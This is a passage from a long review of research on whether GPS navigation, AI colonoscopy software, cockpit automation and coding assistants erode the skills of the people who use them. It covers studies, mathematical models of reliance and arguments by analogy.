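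The same check at the follow-up was even weaker. GPS hours did not correlate significantly with changes in people's ratings, but the estimate of 0.29 had an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which is compatible with almost any relationship. The follow-up also does not show which change came first, because it measured GPS use and the change in scores over the same three years. Someone whose memory for places got worse in the first year for another reason might have used GPS more in the next two.

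Some other trait could explain both heavy GPS use and poor navigation. People who take little interest in their surroundings may follow a phone more often and also notice fewer landmarks in a maze. Dahmani and Bohbot checked one other possible explanation, how much people had driven, and found no significant correlation with performance. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions from 13 people, although their paper's title states the effect as a fact.

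Dahmani and Bohbot did not scan anyone's brain, so their study did not find damage to the hippocampus, although popular accounts often imply that it did. They inferred that heavy GPS users may rely less on the hippocampus from earlier studies that had scanned people solving the same mazes. In those studies, people who used a spatial strategy had more activity and more grey matter there. They also cite a 2017 experiment in which people moved through a film of a city, and the hippocampus was less active when they received instructions than when they chose the turns themselves. Lower activity during guidance does not show that guidance weakens the hippocampus.

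### What larger studies found

In 2024, Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled results from 18 of them:

| Outcome | Average correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

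The wayfinding result does not show that GPS users keep their ability to find the way, because eight of the review's nine wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS. These eight compared people using GPS with people who had a map, a compass or nothing, and most found that GPS helped. Miola and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how people find their way without GPS after using it. The interval for the result is also wide enough to include a fairly strong link in either direction.

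The average for environmental knowledge has a related problem, because it combines surveys of people's habits with experiments in which people used GPS once and then took a test. The surveys agree more closely, and all four that compared reported GPS use with scores on such a test, including the Montreal study, found that heavier users did worse. Miola and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in seven of the 23 studies, moderate in 11 and high in five. Many of the studies gave no evidence that their tests were reliable.

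One study in the review, by Toru Ishikawa in 2019, took more care over whether GPS use weakens navigation or poor navigators use GPS more. People who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered routes less well, even after Ishikawa accounted for their self-rated sense of direction and their scores on spatial aptitude tests. But Topete, He and colleagues note in *How is GPS used?* (2024) that his navigation test had only three trials, too few to measure anyone's ability reliably.

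Topete and colleagues asked 249 students when and how they used GPS. Students with a good sense of direction and those with a poor one both reported using it less as places became more familiar. They used it most often to check travel times and traffic, which even someone with a perfect mental map would not know. The data are self-reported, but they suggest that the students did not follow GPS directions everywhere they went.

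Sixty-one of the students also learned the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, then pointed towards them from different places and put them on a map. Students who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (a correlation of −0.34). But performance had no significant link with how often they used turn-by-turn guidance (−0.23) or planned routes with GPS (0.01).

The questionnaire measures how much people think they need GPS, not how much they use it, and someone who cannot learn the layout of a campus has good reason to think they need it. Among the Montreal drivers, those who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction much lower (−0.58), but those who used it for more hours did not. The study of students is therefore at least as consistent with poor navigators relying on GPS as with GPS making people poor navigators. Topete and colleagues add that both could be true,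 if people who lack confidence use GPS, get less practice and become less confident still.

A study of 61 people could easily miss a weak link with turn-by-turn guidance. Topete and colleagues calculated that they needed 191 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. Two far larger studies tested how well people navigate, and neither found that heavier GPS users did worse.

*Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) describes the first, in which Emre Yavuz and colleagues tested 822 Americans with an average age of 26. The participants played Sea Hero Quest, a phone game in which players study a map and then steer a boat to places on it from memory. Performance in the game predicts how well people find their way in real places. People who relied more on GPS did neither better nor worse. In a group this size, even a correlation of −0.1 would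 probably have been statistically significant, so a link as strong as the one in Montreal is unlikely for this task.

The results may differ because the tasks did. Players of Sea Hero Quest see the layout on a map before they set off, whereas the Montreal drivers had to work it out from inside the maze. Yavuz limits the conclusion to "wayfinding in new places with a map". Years of GPS use might leave people able to follow a map from memory but less inclined to notice landmarks. The questionnaire also covered only the past month, so it could have missed people who had used GPS heavily for years and recently stopped.

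The other large study, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025), tested 895 drivers aged 65 and over. How often they used GPS was not significantly linked to their scores on tests of orientation and memory. But frequent users rated their own orientation lower, so GPS use among these drivers seems to depend more on confidence than on ability.

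Morrissey and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have developed their spatial skills before GPS became common. If so, the study provides little evidence about people who have had GPS since they learned to drive. Most of the GPS users in the study used it rarely or only on some journeys, and just 2% used it every time they drove.

Among the older drivers who did poorly on an orientation test, GPS users drove about 6,400 miles a year and non-users about 5,000. GPS may have given the users the confidence to keep driving, although people who drive a lot also have more reason to get a GPS device.

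Nearly all of these studies rely on what people remember about their GPS use. In *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026) instead used the phones of 217 people in Canada and Australia to record their time on Google Maps over two weeks. The recorded time was not significantly related to self-rated sense of direction or to the ability to rotate shapes mentally. This again suggests that people's opinion of their sense of direction is more closely related to how much they feel they need GPS than to how much they use it.

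The two weeks of records show how well people remember their GPS use, though they cannot show the effect of years of use. At the end of each day, people overestimated their use by only about three minutes on average. Remembering ten years of use is much harder. Random errors in estimates of lifetime hours would make a real link look weaker, so the true correlation among the Montreal drivers could be stronger than −0.2.

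### Taxi drivers who depend on navigation

If years of GPS use weaken the ability to find the way, the effect should be easiest to see in people who were once very good at it and now use GPS all day. In *How Do In-Car Navigation Aids Impair Expert Navigators’ Spatial Learning Ability?* (2024), Ying, Dong and Fabrikant studied 24 male taxi drivers in Beijing. They had driven taxis for about 21 years on average and used navigation systems for about eight, so most had worked for years without one. Thirteen preferred to have navigation on constantly and used it for about 5.5 hours a day. The other 11 used it only when they felt they needed it, or never, and averaged 1.7 hours a day.

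The drivers watched each of two videos of short drives through Modena, Italy, three times. The researchers tracked their eyes and recorded electrical activity in their brains. They then asked the drivers to pick out photographs of places on the route, remember which way the car had gone at each junction, and sketch a map.

| Average correct answers | Low dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
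| Places recognised, first route | 77% | 66% |
| Places recognised, second route | 90% | 79% |
| Turns remembered, first route | 84% | 75% |
| Turns remembered, second route | 89% | 78% |

Highly dependent drivers recognised significantly fewer places than the other drivers, and the distances on their maps were less accurate. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how often or how long they looked at things. The highly dependent drivers also had more of a type of brain activity that researchers take as a sign of mental effort. Ying and colleagues conclude that these drivers see as much as the others but have more trouble storing it in memory.

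If this result holds, telling people to look up from the device is not enough. But the evidence that the drivers' gaze was normal is thin. The researchers had usable eye recordings from only 17 drivers for one route and 15 for the other, so they could have missed a fairly large difference. They counted eye movements but did not compare what the drivers looked at. The videos also showed only the road ahead, so the drivers could not look around as they would in a real car.

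In the study by Ying and colleagues, the highly dependent drivers also remembered 9 to 11 percentage points fewer turns, almost the same gap as for places. The gap for turns was not statistically significant because the scores varied more, and Ying and colleagues conclude that dependence on navigation impairs memory for places but not for turns. That would fit the theory of two strategies, since turn-by-turn guidance gives people constant practice with turns, but more varied scores are a poor reason to conclude that memory for turns was unaffected.

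Nobody had tested these drivers before they started using navigation, so those who chose to leave it on may always have found it hard to learn streets. The two groups rated their sense of direction similarly, but the Montreal study showed how little such ratings can reveal. The highly dependent group was also about four years older on average, a difference that just missed statistical significance and could account for some of the gap in memory.

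### How strong the link is and how to find its cause

The best-supported link is between GPS use and how well people learn the layout of a new place. Heavier or more dependent users do somewhat worse, with correlations mostly between −0.2 and −0.35. At a correlation of −0.2, about 56% of the heavier half of users would score in the bottom half, compared with 44% of the lighter half. These correlations are too weak to tell from a person's GPS habits whether they are good at learning their way around.

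People who feel dependent on GPS also tend to rate their sense of direction as poor. This link is stronger, with a correlation of almost −0.6 in two studies, but it is also the easiest to explain without assuming that GPS does harm. The largest study found no link between GPS use and the ability to reach a destination unaided, which is what most people mean by finding the way.

All of these comparisons could miss a loss that affects everyone. Most of the Montreal drivers used GPS at least once a week. If weekly use were enough to weaken a person's skills, heavy and light users would have lost about the same amount, and comparing them would show little difference.

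Researchers would have to change how much people use GPS to settle the cause. The nearest attempt so far is a 2018 experiment by Iveta Fajnerová and colleagues, described by Miola and colleagues. Participants used smart glasses with GPS guidance for about three hours a week over three months, and their wayfinding did not change significantly compared with that of people who had no aid. But Miola and colleagues rated the experiment's risk of bias as high, and three months is short compared with ten years of driving.

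A better trial would recruit people who follow turn-by-turn guidance on most journeys and randomly ask half of them to study the map before leaving and then put the phone away. The phones would record whether they did. At the start and again after a year or two, everyone would explore an unfamiliar town without a device, then point to places, take shortcuts and find their way back. The trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If the people who put their phones away improved, it would show that regular guidance had been holding their skills back, but not whether they had lost those skills or never developed them. To find that out, researchers would also have to follow new drivers from their first months on the road.

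Few people would agree to give up GPS for years, so researchers may have to rely on natural experiments, in which something outside people's control changes what they do. Coutrot, Kievit and colleagues (2025), in *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability*, used this approach to study schooling. A taxi company that installed GPS in some cities years before others would allow a similar study, because the drivers would not have chosen when to start using it. Researchers would still need test scores from before the installation, which a company is unlikely to have unless someone plans the study in advance.

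## Whether professionals lose skills they had

Hospitals often have records of how well people worked before they had a tool, which studies of GPS lack. Four Polish clinics had such records when they began using AI in colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

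### The Polish clinics

In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. The comparison left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after installation, while doctors were getting used to the software.

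The 19 doctors had about 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time before the AI was installed (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained significant after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after). They found cancer in six patients before the AI was installed and eight afterwards. If they were missing more growths, the additional ones were probably mostly less dangerous, although the study was too small to rule out a change in how many dangerous ones they missed.

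In a comment published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Scimex.

### Other explanations for the drop

The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI throughout, so it does not show whether detection would have fallen anyway. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that in another study, of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, detection rates fell slightly at the sites that did not use AI.

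The patients in Poland also changed. After installation, more of them were men and more were sedated, both of which usually go with higher detection. But they were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but they could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination because they did not know it for 37% of patients.

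Budzyń and colleagues also note that the clinics did almost twice as many of these examinations after installation (1,382, including those with AI). Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. The doctors were not necessarily busier, since they no longer had screening examinations to do. But people from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways that age and sex do not capture. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

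The drop was 12.1 points at the clinic with the highest initial rate and much smaller at the two clinics with the lowest. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average even if nothing changes, so some of that clinic's drop might have happened without AI. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the men's drop was not statistically significant. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so a few individuals may account for much of the result.

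Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI. That was higher than the rate without AI in the same months but lower than the rate before the clinics had AI, although the difference from the earlier rate was not significant after adjustment. This pattern could be explained by a change in patients, which would lower detection with and without AI, or by a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI on some days makes doctors worse on days without it, trials that compare the two exaggerate the benefit of AI.

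Even if AI caused the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks. In a published letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when they had AI. A habit of searching less could fade soon after doctors stop using the software, unlike deskilling, which is a lasting loss. Budzyń and colleagues replied to this and other letters, describing their study as "hypothesis-generating" and calling for trials with control groups.

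### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, done before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, rather than adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

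| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors seemed to improve, but the improvement almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last period, which raised the group's average.

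Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, those in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped. A temporary effect could therefore have shown up in Poland but worn off in Norway.

The Norwegian results do not rule out a modest loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have detected a decline limited to the smallest growths.

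A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors kept using AI throughout. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection rates in the rooms without AI did not decline. In those rooms, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. But over three years, doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill from using it.

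Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors at the Japanese hospital found significantly more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. Such a difference would weaken the comparison between the rooms, but it would not by itself explain why unaided detection did not decline over three years.

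### Flying by hand and keeping track of the flight

Airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades, do not seem to lose all their skills at the same rate. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

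Flying by hand also needs practice. In 2010, Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues linked pilots' manual control to their recent flying experience. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study in which airline pilots' manual flying depended much more on how recently they had practised than on their total experience. These are correlations, and pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often.

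*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) cites a study by Volz and Dorneich as evidence that automating flight planning can weaken the mental skills it replaces.

Krakauer also describes a meta-analysis of 53 studies of people who stopped using a skill after training. After a year, their performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, and mental skills that require accuracy had faded faster than physical skills that require speed. From a curve fitted to these results, Krakauer estimates that half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for mental skills and 106 days for physical ones. Doctors who have practised for 28 years and still often work unaided should lose much less than people who stop altogether.

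Diagnosing an illness or finding a bug is more like keeping track of a flight than steering the plane, because a person has to hold several facts in mind and notice when one does not fit. If the pattern in pilots also applies to doctors and programmers, surgeons would keep their manual skill longer than physicians keep their diagnostic accuracy, and programmers would still remember how to write a loop after they got worse at working out why a program fails. Spotting a polyp on a screen is a trained visual skill that does not fit well with either kind of task. Doctors using the Polish software still steered the camera themselves, so they had no reason to lose their manual skill.

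Casner's results also suggest that people can keep mental skills by closely following what the automation does. A doctor who works out why an AI has suggested a diagnosis, rather than just clicking "accept", still practises diagnosing.

### How few studies measure lost skill

Many more articles discuss deskilling in medicine than measure it. When Budzyń and colleagues searched for research on colonoscopy up to November 2024, they found guidelines and reviews that warned of deskilling but no original study that had tested for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on clinicians' skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. The review does not include the Norwegian and Japanese studies, and *Reply to Henry and East* cites two more. All five studies are about colonoscopy, and one concerns trainees.

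There is even less evidence on programmers. METR's trials measured how long tasks took, and Shen and Tamkin tested what developers had learned about an unfamiliar library. Neither tested whether experienced programmers had become worse at something they could once do. Krakauer cites an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, in which people who delegated work to AI were fast and made few errors but showed the least independent understanding. The analysis compares people who work in different ways, so those who delegate may have understood less from the start.

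Surveys cannot fill this gap. Krakauer also cites research in which people who use AI more report less critical thinking, but such reports may reflect a loss of confidence or worry picked up from the news. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how fast they had just worked, and they would probably find it even harder to judge whether their debugging had got worse over two years.

### When losing a skill does no harm

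In another letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that what looks like deskilling may be "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, doctors can spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel, telling dangerous growths from harmless ones and deciding what to do next. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this to the use of calculators and autopilot.

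Van de Sande and colleagues argue that reallocation becomes unsafe if an institution does not preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent, working badly or misleading.

A rough calculation shows how much the availability of AI matters. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If AI raised the Polish doctors' original rate by that much, from 28.4% to 34.1%, while their unaided rate fell to 22.4%, patients would be better off on average as long as AI was available for more than about 51% of examinations. At a clinic where the software often breaks down, or for a doctor who also works at a hospital without it, the lost skill could outweigh the gains from AI. The Polish doctors' actual rate with AI was only 25.3%. If that figure reflects the doctors and not a change in patients, patients were worse off even when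 the software was on.

Misleading output is a harder problem, because the software can be running normally when the doctor needs the old skill. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who search for the software's marks will miss growths it does not recognise. Noticing a polyp the software has missed takes the same skill as finding it without the software, and the same is true of much debugging. Someone who can no longer do long division, however, can still notice that a calculator's answer is ten times too large. The comparison with calculators therefore holds only where people can check the tool without the skill they have lost.

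Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work or simulator practice with the AI turned off. The separate records would also help determine whether skills are fading, provided hospitals start keeping them before they install the AI.

### A loop between skill and reliance

People who lose skill may rely on a tool more, practise less and lose more skill as a result. Krakauer describes this "vicious circle" among pilots, who lose confidence when they have few chances to fly by hand and then prefer to leave the automation on. In experiments he cites, people who handed over part of one task were more likely to do so on the next.

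These findings support parts of the loop, but Krakauer acknowledges that no study has yet measured skill and reliance together in one setting over time. The Polish study could not have detected the loop because the date determined whether the software was on, so a doctor who felt less sure of working alone could not choose to use it more.

Lambiotte's mathematical model describes where such a loop could lead if workers choose for themselves and copy their colleagues. Each worker has a skill *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the value of the work they do alone. Work done with AI is worth *b*, whoever does it. If *b* is 0.6, AI-assisted work is worth 60% as much as the work an expert does alone.

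Skill grows while people work alone and shrinks while they use AI:

- working alone: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
- using AI: ds/dt = −λs

The number λ sets how fast skills change. At a rate λᵣ, each worker looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy that person's way of working, with a higher chance if the colleague's work is worth more. If *x* is the share of people who use AI and *m* is the average skill of those who do not, then

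dx/dt = λᵣ × β × x(1 − x) × (b − m)

where β is how strongly people respond to differences in results. The last bracket determines the direction. AI use spreads if AI-assisted work is worth more than the average work of people without AI, and shrinks if it is worth less.

If everyone starts as an expert, *m* is 1. AI then spreads only if it performs better than the experts, which means *b* must be above 1, the first tipping point.

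Going back is harder. Suppose everyone has used AI for so long that their skill is close to zero, and one person stops. That person's work is worth almost nothing at first, so few colleagues will copy it, and the person may return to AI before recovering much skill. With Lambiotte's illustrative figures, people reconsider about once a week and skills take about five weeks to adapt. If results have little influence on the choice, someone who stops using AI lasts two weeks on average. Their average skill over that time is

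λ / (λ + λᵣ/2) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

Others follow someone who relearns the skill only if the value of AI-assisted work is below a second tipping point. When people respond more strongly to results, as Lambiotte mostly assumes, that point is 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, a group of experts keeps working without AI and a group that depends on AI keeps using it, even though both have the same tool. At a value of 0.6, for example, the dependent group would produce better work if everyone relearned the skill, but nobody works without AI long enough for others to follow.

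The second tipping point depends on how fast people relearn a skill. If they relearn twice as fast, the tipping point rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so AI does not have to become as poor before people go back to working without it. Lambiotte concludes that training people who return to unaided work should make returning easier. Slowing the loss of skill would not move this tipping point, but a temporary AI advantage would have to last longer to make a group dependent.

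Lambiotte simulated such an advantage by temporarily raising the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. The simulated people also chose at random 2% of the time. The group always went back to working alone when the advantage lasted 15 weeks, and always stayed with AI when it lasted 17 weeks or more.

Two groups with the same average skill and the same share of AI users can end up in opposite states depending on who has the skill, because colleagues see the results of people who work without AI. In one set of simulations, skill among people working without AI contributed about three times as much to a group's recovery as the same amount of skill among AI users.

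Two other models also have one tipping point for becoming dependent and another for recovering. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI-assisted work loses value as more people use similar tools and their work becomes less original. A population can get stuck depending on AI only if the loss of skill outweighs this effect. In the paper's main example, the population switches to AI when AI's benefit rises to about 0.93 of the value of expert work, and switches back only when it falls to about 0.33. More varied AI output would make switching back harder, because AI-assisted work would keep more of its value.

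Krakauer models a single user and varies how available the tool is, from 0 to 1. A skilled user becomes dependent when availability passes 0.87 and recovers only when it drops below 0.38. A beginner can become dependent at any availability above about 0.38, so Krakauer recommends teaching a skill before introducing the tool.

### Data and assumptions in the models

| Part of the models | Basis |
|---|---|
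| Unused skills fade | Data on skill loss after training |
| People with less skill rely on tools more | Data, mainly from short experiments |
| Skill falls to zero, or close to it, with continued AI use | Assumption |
| AI-assisted work is equally good whatever the user's skill | Assumption in Lambiotte and in Frigerio and colleagues |
| Workers copy successful colleagues without considering their own skill | Assumption in Lambiotte and in Frigerio and colleagues |
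| Values of the tipping points | Calculated from numbers the researchers chose |

Lambiotte states that the model is not calibrated against data, so its figure of 17 weeks is not a forecast for any profession. If people reconsidered once a month instead of once a week, and their skills also changed about four times more slowly, the same calculation would give well over a year.

The assumption that people of all skill levels do equally good work with AI is doubtful for programming. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did. When Lambiotte let skill add 40% as much to AI-assisted work as to unaided work, the range of values in which a group can get stuck shrank from 0.24 to 0.05. A group is therefore much less likely to get stuck where the quality of AI-assisted work still depends heavily on the user's expertise.

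The models also rest partly on the studies whose results are disputed. Lambiotte cites the Montreal study of GPS users and the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence that tools erode skills. Krakauer rates the GPS evidence as "strong", although the Montreal follow-up had only 13 drivers. The three models agree largely because they all assume that using the tool erodes skill, so their agreement is not independent evidence that professionals will become stuck.

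Krakauer proposes making a tool more available to the same people and then less available, to see whether their skill returns at the same level of availability at which it was lost. The Norwegian trial did something similar, and the experienced doctors performed about as well at the end as at the start. But the researchers took the software away from everyone. A test of the loop would have to let doctors choose when to use it, and regularly measure how well they work without it.

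## Whether findings from one domain hold in another

Krakauer uses the same equations for drivers, pilots and people who work with language models. Popular writers also generalize across tools, but without equations, when they argue that GPS has ruined our sense of direction, so AI will ruin our thinking. Both argue by analogy that because two tools are alike in some ways and one has a certain effect, the other probably has it too.

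### What makes an analogy a good argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) states that irrelevant similarities should not affect the conclusion of an analogy, however many there are. For example, the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. But unless moons help to produce life, finding more planets with moons gives no reason to expect more life.

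In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for an argument by analogy. The two things compared must share observable features, those features must be causally related to the effect being predicted, and there must be no known essential difference between the two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these requirements as useful but too strict. For example, in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His argument was reasonable, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Which differences are essential also depends on what one wants to conclude.

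Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, replaces these rules with two conditions. The shared features must have a clear connection to the effect in the familiar case. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to block it.

A series of British court cases shows how one difference can matter more than many similarities. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable when a customer fell ill from a snail in a bottle of ginger beer that she could not examine first. A court later applied the same principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But another court refused to apply it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to inspect the crane and knew about the defects. A crane resembles a lift more than a bottle does, but the person's chance to check mattered more. The same difference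 matters when comparing a pilot who can see a contradicting gauge with a driver who cannot know that a bridge has closed.

An analogy can only show that an idea deserves testing. Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that analogies are much weaker than statistical arguments, and that people typically use them for subjects they do not yet understand well. An experiment in which researchers give doctors wrong advice and measure the result is better evidence about doctors than any comparison with drivers.

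### Three claims, three analogies

News reports show that some drivers follow bad directions, but not how many. Flight simulators are a better starting point for the claim that people accept wrong output, because experimenters measured the effect there and have evidence about its cause. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), traced the effect to competing demands on attention. A doctor with a full waiting room faces much the same demands as a pilot with several displays to watch.

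People whose only task was to solve a puzzle with a chatbot still accepted most of its wrong answers. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research that found automation bias in people doing a single task, perhaps because the output was hard to verify. So the same behaviour can have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Giving pilots fewer displays to watch might help them notice a faulty aid, but having less to monitor would not help someone who finds a puzzle too hard.

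Whether the finding about learning applies to AI depends on why guided travellers learn less. If they learn less because they look at a screen instead of the street, the finding hardly applies to programmers, because the code on the screen is what they need to learn. If they learn less because they make no decisions, it applies to anyone who accepts a finished solution. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers with an assistant learned less on average even though the code was in front of them, which fits the second explanation better. But a learner can also ask a chatbot for a hint, and students who received only hints did about as well on the exam as those without AI. The analogy therefore supports predicting less learning with tools that supply answers, but not with AI in general.

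Studies have not established that GPS causes people to lose skill, so the popular argument that AI will do the same depends on an uncertain premise. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that GPS has this effect and, if it does, a 60% chance that AI has it too. The comparison would then support only a 30% chance that AI erodes skill, and any further confidence would have to come from other evidence.

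Research on people who stop using a skill is a firmer starting point, since it shows that their performance declines. Disuse is the shared feature, so this research suggests a risk for programmers who no longer debug anything themselves, but a much smaller one for doctors who still often work unaided.

### How the conditions differ

| | Phone navigation | Clinical decision support | Coding assistance |
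|---|---|---|---|
| How often the tool is wrong | Seldom on ordinary roads, more often about closures and road surfaces | Depends on the product; CORA was wrong in one decision in eight | Depends on the task |
| How soon an error shows | Often within minutes, at a barrier or dead end | Often weeks later, or never | Seconds if a test fails, years for some security flaws |
| What a check costs | A glance at the road | Another look at the scan, or another test | Reading the code and inventing a test |
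| What the person does with the output | Mostly follows it | Judges it, then decides | Judges it, then edits or accepts it |
| Training and accountability | Trained to drive but seldom to navigate; answers for accidents | Trained, licensed and responsible for patients | Usually trained; answers to an employer |
| Safeguards besides the person | Few | Sometimes a second reader or later tests | Often automatic tests and a colleague's review |

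Drivers are likely to accept a larger share of their tool's errors than doctors or programmers do, because they see so few. This gap will probably close as AI improves. The life-support simulator study supports the link between seeing few errors and trusting the tool, since people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip checks. But frequent errors make people careful only if they notice them. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people without feedback still followed most of its wrong answers.

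Errors that show both quickly and clearly should teach people when to doubt a tool, so drivers and programmers should learn faster than doctors. The physicians in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues learned at once whether each patient had recovered, but still followed worthless labels. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, whereas a barrier across the road leaves a driver in no doubt that the route is wrong, and a failing test is just as clear to a programmer.

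Hidden faults in code should be the hardest errors to catch and blocked roads the easiest, because of the effort needed to check for them. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with help from an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. They may have noticed a mistake and decided it was not worth fixing, so the result does not show that the extra effort stopped them from looking. An employer who wants fewer errors should make them easy to correct as well as easy to check for.

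Walkers who read their route from a map remembered it no better than those given turn-by-turn guidance. This gives little support to the prediction that drivers learn less than people who have to judge a tool's output because drivers mostly follow instructions. People who judge output can also anchor on it and move part of the way towards a wrong estimate, whereas a driver either makes the turn or does not.

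Training should make professionals better than ordinary drivers at rejecting wrong output, and in medicine it seems to help. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe an experiment by Bond and colleagues in which 30 physicians read electrocardiograms. When the computer's diagnosis was wrong, physicians training in cardiology were right 42% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. Knowledge of AI may have a more complex effect. In a study by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 people who identified aircraft, those who knew little about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew most struck the best balance between the two. This pattern suggests that programmers would judge AI advice well, but experience with coding agents made no detectable difference in the experiment by Dissanayake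 and colleagues.

Other safeguards reduce the harm from each error that a person accepts. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 faults and the reviewer catches 40. If automatic tests catch 80% of the rest, 12 reach customers instead of 60. This assumes the tests catch the faults the reviewer misses as often as they catch any others. Reviewers who rely on the tests will miss the same faults as the tests do, and knowing about another safeguard may also make them look less carefully.

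### What reviews can compare

Reviews often report similar rates of automation bias across medicine. Rosbach and colleagues note that their rate of 7% falls within the range of 6% to 11% in a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues. But such a rate depends heavily on how often the researchers' tool was wrong:

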